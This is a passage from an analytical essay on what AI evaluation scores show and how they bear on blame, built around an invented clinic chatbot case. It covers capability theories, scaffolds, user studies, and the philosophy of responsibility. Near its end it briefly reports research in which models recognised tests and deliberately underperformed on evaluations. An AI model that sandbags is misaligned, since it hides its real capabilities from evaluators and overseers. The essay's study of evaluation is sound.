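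A filter can also hide a useful ability. Suppose the integrator's filter deleted any sentence that named a prescription drug, to avoid giving medical advice. Patients would never see the warning, even if the model wrote it every time.

### Where the model ends

The verdict on the filter depends on treating it as part of the model's surroundings. Harding and Sharadin treat everything outside the function at the model's core this way. That function consists of an architecture and its parameters, the numbers set during training. It takes a list of tokens and returns a score for each possible next token. Even the software that cuts text into tokens and the rule that picks a token from the scores are part of the surroundings.

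They draw the line there because evaluators routinely vary these things. Their general rule is that a feature may count as part of the model to the extent that it stays fixed across all evaluations. A very elaborate scaffold, which chains together many calls to a model, may amount to a new model. Oddly, the rule also implies that the same commercial model can arguably have a harmful ability for its developer but lack it for an outside tester. If the tester can reach the model only through a filter, the filter never varies and so arguably counts as part of the model, whereas the developer can switch it off.

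Harding and Sharadin accept this because they regard the boundary as largely a convention. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, likewise hold that no choice is universally correct. A bare model, the same model with instructions and filters, and the full product are different systems with different capabilities. They compare the filtered model to a fragile glass in a protective box and warn against confusing the glass with the glass and box together. They think all evaluations should look at the system that users meet, but that safety tests may need to examine the bare model more thoroughly, because a filter can fail, just as a glass can break inside its box if shaken hard enough. Someone could also copy the parameters without the filter.

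The developer in the clinic case can therefore be right that the model could warn of the danger, even if the patient is also right that the chatbot could not, because they are talking about different systems.

### Training a model never to try

Developers also try to prevent harmful outputs by changing the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, and the model is rewarded for producing the kind they prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that this method usually leaves harmful abilities in place, because it changes the model relatively little, jailbreaks get around it, and even benign further training can undo it. On their account, the model would still succeed if it tried but has become much less likely to try.

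They then imagine training that works so well that no prompt gets the model to try to write hate speech. Most people would say the training had removed the ability. But it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, and the analysis then implies that it still has the ability. Keith Lehrer's example of a man with a bowl of red sweets raised the same problem for the original conditional analysis.

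In reply, Harding and Sharadin doubt that the conditional is definitely true or false when "trying" means so little. They also say they could borrow an amendment from philosophers of human ability, under which a model can do X if some action is *practically available* to it and, if it tried that action, it would typically do X. They measure an action's availability by the probability that the model produces an output that counts as that action. After perfect training, the model has practically no probability of attempting hate speech, so it no longer has the ability. The amendment also handles indirect routes sensibly. A model that refuses a plain request for instructions may still write them out when it is trying to write a thriller, in which case it has the ability.

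The amendment gives the right answers, but it weakens the separation between capability and propensity that made the analysis attractive. The probability that a model attempts something is a propensity, so on the amended account what a model can do depends partly on what it tends to do. The account also needs a cut-off below which an action no longer counts as available, and Harding and Sharadin do not supply one.

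The evaluation procedure has a related gap when a model never attempts the task. A program that prints "banana" whatever anyone types never tries to add, so it never fails at adding. An evaluator who treats zero failures in zero attempts as reliable success would have to conclude that the program can add. Requiring a minimum number of attempts would close this gap, in line with Harding and Sharadin's caution about narrow ranges of attempts. For models that rarely try, they also suggest using further training as evidence. If a small amount of it gets a model to do X, the model could probably do X already, and the computing power needed might indicate how deeply the ability was buried. This evidence is indirect because they count the retrained model as a different one.

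Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that they use "trying" in a thin sense. Philosophers of action often explain trying in terms of the will, but by Harding and Sharadin's test a pocket calculator tries to add. This sense is enough for deciding whether an output of 57 came from addition, but an evaluator's statement that a model "tried" to write hate speech does not imply malice.

### When one success is enough

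For some harmful capabilities, Harding and Sharadin require less reliability, perhaps only a single success. They do not say whether they would also drop the requirement that success not be a coincidence, but they ought to, because a recipe for poison that a model memorised from a textbook is as dangerous as one it worked out for itself. They accept that the plain sense of "can", in which a model can do whatever it does, might matter in deciding where to deploy a model.

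Even if both demands are relaxed, UNIFORM still doesn't count as having the capability. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular recipe 200 tokens long is about 1 in 10^940. Unlike a single correct "57", a single success of that length is strong evidence that something other than luck produced it.

It still matters whether a model avoided a harm by coincidence when judging whether it has the capability to avoid that harm. A chatbot that warned every patient about every drug would have warned the patient with the sore back, but it would not have recognised the danger, and patients would soon stop reading its warnings.

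### Accounts without trying

Evaluators have adopted Harding and Sharadin's vocabulary more readily than their analysis. Carro and colleagues, for example, adopt the background conditions and prompting strategies, but their framework has no step for discarding outputs that were not attempts at the task.

Voudouris and colleagues go further and define capability without referring to trying at all. They treat a capability as a disposition, like fragility, and describe it with a function, p(v | π, θ), which gives the probability of a behaviour v given the features π of the situation and the properties θ of the system. To measure arithmetic, an evaluator would keep the system fixed and vary the number of steps, the number of digits and the amount of carrying. The result is a curve, or a figure taken from it, such as the largest number of steps at which the model still usually succeeds. They think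 a single percentage measures very little. It is like dipping eight makeshift indicators, including a piece of chocolate and a hand, in a cup of tea, finding that five respond, and reporting the tea's temperature as 62.5%.

The curve is useful because it predicts what will happen at a given level of difficulty. It would also tend to expose memorised answers, because success would not fall as the problems got longer. But evaluators still have to separate what a model can do from what it is inclined to do, which is what the condition of "trying" was for. Voudouris and colleagues distinguish features that make a task harder, which reveal capability, from features that change the incentives, which reveal propensity. A patient's one-line message seems to do both, since it hides the danger and also invites a quick answer. The researchers acknowledge that there may be other categories, and that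 nobody yet has a mature theory of which features matter. The comparison with glass may also be a poor fit. The philosopher McGeer distinguishes the dispositions of objects, such as fragility, from the abilities of agents, which include habits and skills, and it is not obvious which kind a language model has.

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, doubt that any one theory of capability is correct. They borrow several from educational testing. The simplest equates capability with the average score. Another estimates an underlying ability and gives more credit for success on harder questions. A third assumes separate skills and includes the probabilities that a test-taker with the skills slips up and that one without them guesses right.

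They applied four such theories to seven language models, using several phrasings of each question. One model was equally accurate on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but its estimated ability was lower on sarcasm because those questions were easier. The skill that models appeared to lack also depended on the theory. When models did badly at recommending films, one theory could account for this only through lower scores for social reasoning. Another theory included a skill called world knowledge, which accounted for much of the poor performance, so the same answers produced markedly higher scores for social reasoning.

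Rewording a question often changes a language model's answer, and Jo and Wilson disagree with Harding and Sharadin about how evaluators should handle this. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" and 56 when the question asks for the sum of 23 and 34. By the behavioural test, neither answer was an attempt to add, so the evaluator discards both. Jo and Wilson would treat the wording as a source of systematic error and average over many phrasings, so the 56 would count against the model. Their method seems better for predicting how well a model will serve people who phrase questions in their own way.

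## How results under favourable prompting differ from results in use

An average over many phrasings predicts how well a model will serve people only if the evaluator chose phrasings that those people would use. An evaluator who looks for the best prompt measures something else. People who argue about a deployed system may have any of these figures in mind:

- *Best-case success* is the success rate under the best conditions that the evaluator found.
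- *Average success* is the success rate over the conditions that the system meets in use, with common conditions counting for more than rare ones.
- *Worst-case success* is the success rate under the worst conditions that the system meets in use.

If p(c) is the success rate under conditions c, and w(c) is the share of use that takes place under those conditions, then:

average success = the sum of w(c) × p(c) over all the conditions met in use

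Best-case success leaves out w(c), so it is the same whether the best conditions occur every day or never.

### The clinic's figures

The 55% in the invented clinic case is an average of this kind. Suppose the clinic collects every conversation involving a dangerous combination of drugs and sorts the patients' messages by how much relevant detail they give. Full messages list all of the patient's medicines, partial ones give some of the relevant details, and vague ones contain little beyond the question.

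| Message | Share of traffic | Success rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 20% | 90% | 18 points |
| Partial | 50% | 60% | 30 points |
| Vague | 30% | 25% | 7.5 points |
| All messages | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5 points |

Average success is 55.5%, compared with 96% under the developer's best prompt, and worst-case success is 25%. The patient with the sore back sent a vague message, so the 25% is the best guide to their chance of getting a warning. That figure is an average over vague messages, some of which contain a hint, such as a mention of bruising. A message with no hint is probably less likely to get a warning.

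The table also helps explain the 40.5-point gap between the developer's figure and the clinic's. If every patient wrote a full message, the chatbot would succeed 90% of the time, so missing information accounts for 34.5 points. The other 6 come from whatever else differs between the tests and the clinic, such as the layout of the message and the integrator's standing instructions.

A developer who improved the model until it flagged 96% of the dangerous combinations in full messages would raise the clinic's average by only 1.2 points. If the clinic instead put a short form in front of the chat, and half of the patients who now write vague messages filled in a complete list of medicines, the average would rise by almost 10 points, to about 65%, with the same model. Without any change to the software, the chatbot would succeed 90% of the time in a hospital pharmacy where staff always typed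 full messages.

### Failures behind a high average

Current models do so well on many tasks that their best-case and average success are almost the same, but they still fail in particular cases. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times, without tools.

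The researchers calculated the chance that a single answer is right, the chance that at least one of 16 answers is right (four to each of the four questions in a family), and the chance that all 16 are right. These can differ greatly. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in five runs out of six, a single-try score of 83%. Any four of the six runs include at least one correct answer, so its chance of succeeding at least once in four tries is 100%. But only five of the 15 ways to pick four runs avoid the wrong answer, so its chance of getting all four right is one third. If it does equally well on every question in the family, its chance of getting all 16 right is (1/3)^4, or about 1%.

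| Model | One try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on one try and averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. The single-try figure is more useful to someone who asks a question once, and the 16-answer figure to a company that sends a model thousands of similar queries. Both figures probably exaggerate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

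The pattern of failures matters as much as their number. GPT-6.2 Astra answered all 16 correctly in 92.4% of the families. If its errors had been scattered at random, that figure would have been about 70%. It was higher because the errors were concentrated on about 2% of the questions, which the model got wrong nearly every time. A user with one of those questions gains almost nothing by asking it again.

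The same user might succeed by asking a slightly different question. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family of four questions, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly in every run. Kelly and colleagues argue that a model without the underlying capability would tend to fail the whole family. On this reading, the models had the generic ability but not the situated ability to answer that question. However, the questions in a family may not be equally hard. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, although the researchers had checked that it followed the same logic as the others.

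Settings that leave best-case success unchanged can greatly affect reliability. Developers now let customers choose how much a model reasons before it answers, and more reasoning costs more. When the researchers raised this setting from low to high on Gemini 4 Carbon, its chance of getting at least one of the 16 answers right stayed close to 100%, but its chance of getting all of them right rose from 63.1% to 80.5%. A deployer who chose the cheaper setting would see little difference in a test that measured only whether the model could do the task.

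### The same model in different scaffolds

Kelly and colleagues tested models without scaffolds, but most people use a model inside a product. In 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how much different kinds of effort improved the performance of GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models. Its 195 tasks included building a small web service, repairing a server and answering hard science questions. In a simple scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4, not yet trained to follow instructions, completed 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version completed 30%. METR then wrote better prompts, added tools, and had a second model choose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. This raised the figure to 38%, an increase that could be due to chance.

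METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model much once it has been competently trained for this kind of work. It also warned that the 5% was probably too low, since its researchers had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. Scaffolds could also lower performance, and two open-source ones did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model.

More recent comparisons have found much larger effects. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which the same model completed between 20% and 80% of 89 command-line tasks, depending on the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of such systems, also reports large differences between scaffolds on a public leaderboard, but adds that newer models often do better than older ones in the same scaffold. The leaderboard is weak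 evidence about what causes these differences, because the teams that entered chose which model to combine with which scaffold.

*GABench* (2026) avoids that problem by running one model, GLM-5-Turbo, in three scaffolds on problems about networks. On one type of problem, its success rate ranged from 27% to 95% depending on the scaffold. No scaffold was best on every type. The Hermes scaffold had the highest score on a second type (91%) and the lowest on a third (7%). *Dynamic Harness Search* (2026) likewise found that scaffolds with four or more cooperating agents were about 50 percentage points more accurate than single-agent ones on questions about financial documents. On arithmetic word problems, the multi-agent scaffolds used about 19 times as much text for almost no gain. An integrator therefore can't tell from a scaffold's results on one task how it will do on another.

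Riegler and colleagues' own experiment is an extreme case because nearly all of the success came from the scaffold. They planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and looked for them with a model of 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. The full system, which also had pattern-matching rules, handwritten test inputs, and a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs, found all nine. When the researchers removed the handcrafted parts, the test inputs the model wrote triggered none of the flaws. The model pointed to the right line of code for two flaws and named the right type for only one.

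The researchers had refined the full system against these same nine flaws over five versions, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do on other software, as they acknowledge. The comparison is still good evidence about where the success came from. They use it to argue that whoever builds a scaffold should have a duty to assess the resulting system. They did not test larger models, so the experiment does not show that scaffolds generally matter more than models.

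The effect of a scaffold also depends on the model used with it. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) tested three models with four sets of standing instructions and collected 180 conversations on medical, legal and technical questions. One set was plain, and the others told the model to ask clarifying questions first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to help the user check the answer. Two raters, who did not know which instructions the model had received, scored each conversation from 0 to 2 on several qualities.

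One of the scores measured how well a reply helped the user check it, for example by stating its assumptions. On questions that left out important details, the checking instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00, the highest possible score. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under all four sets of instructions. Llama-4-Scout did best with the plain instructions, averaging 1.25, and averaged only 0.50 with the checking instructions, though this drop could be due to chance. Each average comes from only 12 conversations, but the contrast between Claude and GPT-4o is too large to be due to chance.

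Vishwarupe and colleagues also imagine two clinics that use the same model. One passes patients' questions straight to it, and the other instructs it to ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies before it answers. Patients at the two clinics would get very different replies, but no test of the model alone could show this. The logic is sound, but the experiment suggests that the second clinic should check whether its instructions work. When told to ask clarifying questions first, Claude scored only 0.67 out of 2 for clarifying the request, GPT-4o scored 1.00, and Llama scored 0.33, the same as with the plain instructions. If the integrator in the medicines case had added "ask what else the patient takes", the chatbot might have saved the patient from harm or might have answered as before.

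### When people ask the questions

Software can give a model a complete description of a problem every time, whereas people leave things out and may ignore a good answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this by giving 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios and asking them to imagine that the symptoms were their own. Participants chose a course of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search.

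When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and significantly worse at naming a relevant condition.

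In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, compared with 94.9% when they were given the full scenario. Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant supplied more later, sometimes because the model asked. This is a small sample, but it supports the assumption in the clinic case that patients often leave out what matters. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

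Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues scored the models on medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while the participants' success rate was below 20%. They also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well in different scenarios from real people.

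The study is limited because its participants were not ill, and a frightened person might describe symptoms more or less carefully than they did. It also tested models from 2024. Newer models do better on medical exams, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether users will benefit.

The poor performance of simulated patients is a reason for caution about other research that relies on simulated users. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared 15 models on tasks given either as one complete instruction or in pieces over several messages. Performance fell by an average of 39% when the instructions came in pieces. The paper distinguishes "aptitude", performance in the best simulated conversations, from "unreliability", the gap between the best and the worst. Aptitude fell somewhat, but most of the decline came from greater unreliability. The models tended to guess the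 missing details early and then keep relying on those guesses.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes the explanation. The simulated users never corrected a model's wrong assumptions, as many real people would, and the paper attributes the failures to a mismatch between what users wrote and what they meant. Performance recovered substantially when a separate program rewrote users' messages to make their aims clear, which suggests that a better scaffold could prevent much of the loss. Rewriting would not have been enough in the clinic, because the patient had never told the chatbot about the blood thinner.

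Experts can also fail to get a model's best results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with or without GPT-4. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

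Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, compares this result with that of a follow-up trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, which used the same cases and scoring. In the new workflow, the physician and the model assessed each case separately, and the model then synthesised the two assessments. Physicians scored between 82% and 85% this way, compared with 75% for those who used conventional resources. Lin comments that "the model did not change; the workflow did." However, the scaffold also changed, because the second trial used a customised GPT-4 with its own standing instructions.

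People do sometimes perform better with a model's help. In the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered questions about managing patients' care, which often had no single right answer. Those with ordinary access to GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. There is therefore no standard reduction that can be applied to a model's score to predict how well people will do with it. Predicting that requires testing the particular system with the people who will use it.

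### Why the gap runs both ways

Riegler and colleagues call a developer's test result a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone with a better scaffold, more computing power or better ideas may get more out of it. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the same kind of evidence an upper bound on what anyone can claim about a deployment. The two statements are compatible because they concern different quantities.

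An evaluator can try only some of the possible conditions, so the best result they find can't be higher than the best possible result, unless luck or leaked answers inflated it. Riegler and colleagues are right in this sense. The average success rate in use can't be higher than the success rate under the best conditions that users meet. If the evaluator tested those conditions or better ones, the test result is an upper bound on the average, as it is in the clinic.

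Results under favourable prompting are not an upper bound on performance in use when the deployed system has tools that the tested one lacked. Lin cites an experiment in which giving GPT-4 retrieved documents improved its factual accuracy by 32.6% to 49%. A developer who tested such a model without retrieval would underestimate how well it works even for ordinary customers when the product includes retrieval.

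A single test of a harmful capability can underestimate what a skilled outsider could get from a model and overestimate how often the model produces harmful output in ordinary use. Suppose a developer's testers get a dangerous recipe out of a model in 2% of attempts. A skilled and determined outsider might succeed in 30% of attempts, while the rate across all ordinary conversations would be close to zero because hardly anyone asks for such a thing.

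Evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities try to get the best performance they can from a model because malicious users will do the same. METR gave two further reasons in guidelines it published in 2024. Anyone who steals a model can train it further, and a developer might have adjusted a model to fail the specific tasks in a test while keeping most of the relevant skill. METR therefore advised evaluators to separate "real" failures from "spurious" ones, such as refusals and software bugs, which a little more work would fix. Evaluators could fix the spurious failures or count those attempts as successes.

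This is sensible for someone who wants to know what a thief could do with a model, but it would badly mislead the clinic. If a chatbot answers before it asks about other medicines, one extra instruction might fix the fault, so an evaluator could classify it as spurious and count the conversation as a success, even though the patient got no warning. The experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues also shows that it is hard to predict which faults are easy to fix, since the same instructions transformed one model and had no effect on another. METR described its guidelines as informed guesses that it had not yet confirmed by experiment.

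Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Riegler and colleagues cite research in which models deliberately underperformed on evaluations.

Published research tends to understate what current systems can do because it often tests older models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models and, where they could, compared the models tested with the best one available at the time of testing. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind on a common capability index. That is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the testing dates, and the median gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 scored papers that gave a date.

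The delay between testing and publication adds to this. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, but their paper appeared in February 2026. Many papers also omit the settings. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full papers on models that can reason before answering stated whether reasoning was switched on. Without that detail, a lawyer who cites a published score cannot tell whether the model was tested the way the deployer ran it.

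## Which kind of ability blame requires

A lawyer who finds a score with all its settings attached still has to get from the score to a claim about blame. The usual argument is short:

1. Tests show that the system can avoid harm of this kind.
2. Whoever can avoid a harm, and does not, is answerable for it.
3. The harm happened, so somebody is answerable for it.

In the clinic case, premise 1 rests on the developer's 96%, which is evidence of a generic ability. Premise 2 is plausible only if "can" refers to situated ability. A lifeguard asleep at home on her day off can still rescue swimmers in the generic sense, but nobody would hold her responsible if a child drowned at her beach that afternoon.

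The argument therefore uses "can" in two senses, and it still fails if the word has the same sense throughout. If "can" refers to generic ability in both premises, the sleeping lifeguard is a counterexample to premise 2. If it refers to situated ability in both, the 96% figure no longer supports premise 1, and the chatbot's 25% success rate on vague messages supports it very little.

The argument also shifts from a chatbot to a company. Premise 1 is about the chatbot, so if the argument worked, it would make the chatbot answerable. Most people who make this argument want to blame the company, so they need to show what the company could have done.

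The clinic may similarly argue in its defence that nobody is to blame, because the chatbot could not have warned about a drug that nobody mentioned. But the chatbot could have asked what else the patient was taking, as a good pharmacist would. This defence treats the ability to avoid a harm as necessary for blame, whereas premise 2 treats it as sufficient. Few philosophers think it is sufficient, because blame also depends on what people knew and what their duties were. Philosophers disagree about whether it is necessary and, if so, which kind of ability blame requires.

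### Ought implies can

According to the principle that "ought implies can", usually associated with Immanuel Kant, nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) uses it to derive a condition on blame. If Kristin is blameworthy for robbing a bank, she ought not to have robbed it, and if she ought not to have, she could have refrained. So she is blameworthy only if she could have refrained.

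A less formal version rests on the question "What would you have had me do?" Suppose Trent coughs loudly during Maggie's lecture because an insect has flown into his mouth. If she complains, he can ask her this, and if she has no answer, it seems wrong to blame him. The same question would not help the clinic, because there are several good answers. For example, the clinic could have asked patients to list their medicines before the chat began.

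The implications of "ought implies can" depend on what "can" means. Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, defends the principle with "can" meaning both ability and opportunity at the time of the obligation. He argues that an obligation to do something gives a person a reason to do it, and that a reason for action must be a reason for something the person could potentially do. People can potentially do only what they have both the ability and the opportunity to do. On this view, the sleeping lifeguard has no obligation because she lacks the opportunity to act.

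For Vranas, being able to do something doesn't require that success be likely. A chess player can beat an opponent who usually beats her. But ability does require know-how, so someone who doesn't know the rules can't play chess just because his hands could happen to make legal moves. Vranas also holds that obligations depend on the facts rather than on what a person has reason to believe. A clinic could therefore have an obligation it had no means of discovering, and it would be unfair to blame the clinic for failing to meet it.

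Vranas accepts that, under the principle, an obligation lapses when a person becomes unable to meet it, though new obligations usually take its place. He imagines a student who goes to the cinema instead of writing a paper and then tells the professor, three minutes before the deadline, that he no longer has to hand one in because he can't. The professor protests that such an easy way out would make a joke of morality, but Vranas sides with the student about those last three minutes.

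His best argument for this is about a borrowed book. Suppose you promised to return a rare book to a friend by nine o'clock but left it in a distant country, and at half past eight you can buy the only other copy. You ought to buy it and give it to your friend. You are not also obliged to return the first copy by nine, so that obligation must already have lapsed. The student may have no duty at 8:57 to hand in a paper by nine, but he can still be blamed for how he spent the previous evening.

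Robert Stern warns against using the principle to fit moral standards to whatever people can do, arguing that the usual reasons for accepting it are too weak to support that use. This seems right for organisations too, since a clinic should not be able to lower the standard of care it owes patients by buying a weak chatbot.

### Blame without alternatives

In *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) denied that blame requires the ability to do otherwise. In a well-known version of his example, a neurosurgeon called Black has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. If Jones shows any sign of deciding to vote for the Democrat, the device will make him vote for the Republican. Jones decides on his own to vote Republican, and the device does nothing. He could not have voted otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible for his vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia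 of Philosophy, Frankfurt later said that his main point was the difference between making an action unavoidable, which is all Black does, and bringing it about.

Critics ask how the device can predict what Jones will do. If some earlier sign guarantees his vote, people who think such guarantees rule out responsibility will deny that he is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee his vote, Jones could still have voted for the Democrat. Frankfurt's defenders have built more elaborate cases to avoid this dilemma, and philosophers still disagree about whether any of them works.

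Another reply is that blame requires only a generic ability, and Jones keeps his generic ability to vote for the Democrat because the device never interferes with him. But the sleeping lifeguard also keeps her generic ability, so something else must explain why she is blameless.

Frankfurt's examples are about actions, but the clinic's problem is an omission, which is harder for his view. Suppose a lazy lifeguard ignores a drowning swimmer, not knowing that a current would have stopped him from reaching her. He is to blame for not trying, but it is much less clear that he is to blame for her death. Similarly, suppose the model never wrote a warning, but the integrator's filter would have deleted one anyway. The filter does not explain why the model wrote no warning, so the developer can't use it to defend the model. The filter still matters to the patient's case, because a better model behind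 it would not have helped.

### Blame without generic ability

Many philosophers who deny that blame requires situated ability still think it requires generic ability. If John never learned to swim, he seems blameless for not rescuing a child from a deep lake. Cyr and Swenson, in *Moral Responsibility without General Ability*, reject even this requirement. They imagine a basketball player, Shaq, who sinks about 5% of his free throws and so lacks the generic ability to sink them. Before one attempt, an infallible predictor tells him that he will score if he shoots now. He decides not to shoot. It seems fair to hold him responsible for failing to score, because he knew he only had to try.

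They also describe a case without a predictor. No golfer has the generic ability to make a hole-in-one, but heavy rain has left one green sloping down towards the hole from every side. Andrew sees that he would succeed if he tried. He is far ahead and wants a close game, so he aims for the rough instead.

An opponent could say that Shaq does have a narrow but relevant generic ability to sink free throws whenever an infallible predictor has said that he will. Cyr and Swenson reply that he is responsible simply for not sinking a free throw, and that he lacks the generic ability to sink free throws. They also give an example in which a goddess whose predictions are usually false tells a man which lottery numbers will win. He has good evidence that she is reliable, and this time she is right, but he doesn't buy a ticket. He has no generic ability to win when she predicts the numbers, yet he still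 seems responsible for not winning. This second reply is better because it doesn't depend on how we describe the omission.

A different objection is that Shaq is directly responsible only for not shooting, when he was perfectly able to shoot, and is responsible for the lost point only as a result. To answer it, Cyr and Swenson have to imagine a man who usually falls unconscious when he attempts anything, and a predictor who assures him that this time he won't. This case is so strange that it is hard to put much weight on anyone's reaction to it.

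Cyr and Swenson's most useful example for the clinic is a small variation on the Shaq case. Shaq would have scored, but nobody tells him so, and he doesn't shoot because he expects to miss. Now he seems blameless. The two versions differ in what he knows. He lacks the generic ability in both, so it can't explain why he seems blameless only in this one. Cyr and Swenson conclude that if blame requires any ability to do otherwise, it requires both an opportunity and knowing how to succeed in the particular circumstances. For example, someone at a safe who lacks the combination is free to enter any numbers but doesn't know how to open it. Kittle similarly argues that some conditions philosophers classify as knowledge requirements are really conditions on being able to do otherwise.

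These cases make it risky to excuse people because of a model's low test score. Suppose a pharmacist uses a model that catches only 5% of dangerous drug combinations. An engineer tells her that it will catch the one in front of her if she types the drug's chemical name instead of its brand name. If she doesn't do this, the model's low score doesn't excuse her. It can be just as misleading to blame someone because of a high score, since a person who has no idea what brings out a model's ability is in the same position as Shaq without the predictor.

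### Competence and a fair opportunity

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart wrote in 1961 that people should be punished only if they had "the normal capacities, physical and mental" to obey the law and "a fair opportunity to exercise these capacities". *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* (Brink and Nelkin 2013) develops this into a general account of blame. On this account, a blameworthy person must be competent, meaning able to recognise wrongdoing and act on that recognition (philosophers call this responsiveness to reasons). Their situation must also give them a fair chance to use that competence. Insanity excuses people because it undermines competence. Duress excuses a competent person because it denies them that fair chance, as when someone drives a getaway car because robbers have threatened his child.

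Blame requires that people have the competence to act on good reasons, whether or not they use it. If blame also required them to use that competence, every wrongdoer would have an excuse, since wrongdoers by definition fail to act on good reasons. For example, never opening the chatbot's logs does not excuse a clinic manager who could have read them.

Brink and Nelkin also deny that one success under extreme conditions proves competence. The legal scholar Stephen Morse argued that addicts can resist their cravings because they would do so with a gun to their heads, much as Kant thought that a man could control his lust if he saw a gallows waiting for him. Brink and Nelkin respond with the example of a woman so afraid of public places that she would leave her house only under an immediate threat of death. The fact that she would leave then is a poor reason to blame her for staying in on an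 ordinary day. They require people to recognise and act on good reasons *regularly*, and they deliberately leave that word vague.

How much competence blame requires may depend on the situation. Adolescents are worse than adults at resisting pressure from friends, so the same pressure may excuse a teenager but not an adult. A similar adjustment seems fair for organisations, since a rural clinic with no technical staff is less likely to notice a flaw in a chatbot than a hospital group with its own software team.

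Morse (2023), in *Criminal Responsibility Reconsidered*, doubts that the idea of fair opportunity adds anything to competence and situational control. He may be right, but the conclusion in the clinic case is the same either way, because it depends on those two conditions under either description. Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, objects that Brink's version of the theory cannot explain why it matters whether people know that they are doing wrong. The clinic's staff are more likely to be ignorant of a fact, namely how badly the chatbot handles short messages. Brink and Nelkin's theory can account for that kind of ignorance. They mention dim light that prevents someone from seeing a person in need, and a score of 96% printed without its test conditions has much the same effect.

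The competence and opportunity that matter here belong to the people at the clinic, not to the chatbot. The developer's 96% figure is relevant to the opportunity those people had because it shows that a safer arrangement was possible, but it does not show that they knew of the arrangement or could afford it.

All of this concerns blame, not legal liability. Brink and Nelkin strongly object to punishing people who are not at fault, but they note that when civil law makes such people pay, the penalty is only money. *Interpreting Action with Norms* (Figueroa Rubio, 2024) examines legal cases in which it seems plausible to hold people responsible even though they could not do what the law required.

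### Answering for a lost ability

A drunk driver who cannot brake in time has neither the competence nor the opportunity to stop, but nobody accepts this as an excuse, because she chose to drink. Philosophers call this reasoning *tracing*. They trace the inability back to an earlier choice, made when the person could have done otherwise, and hold the person responsible because of that choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the idea as standard since Aristotle.

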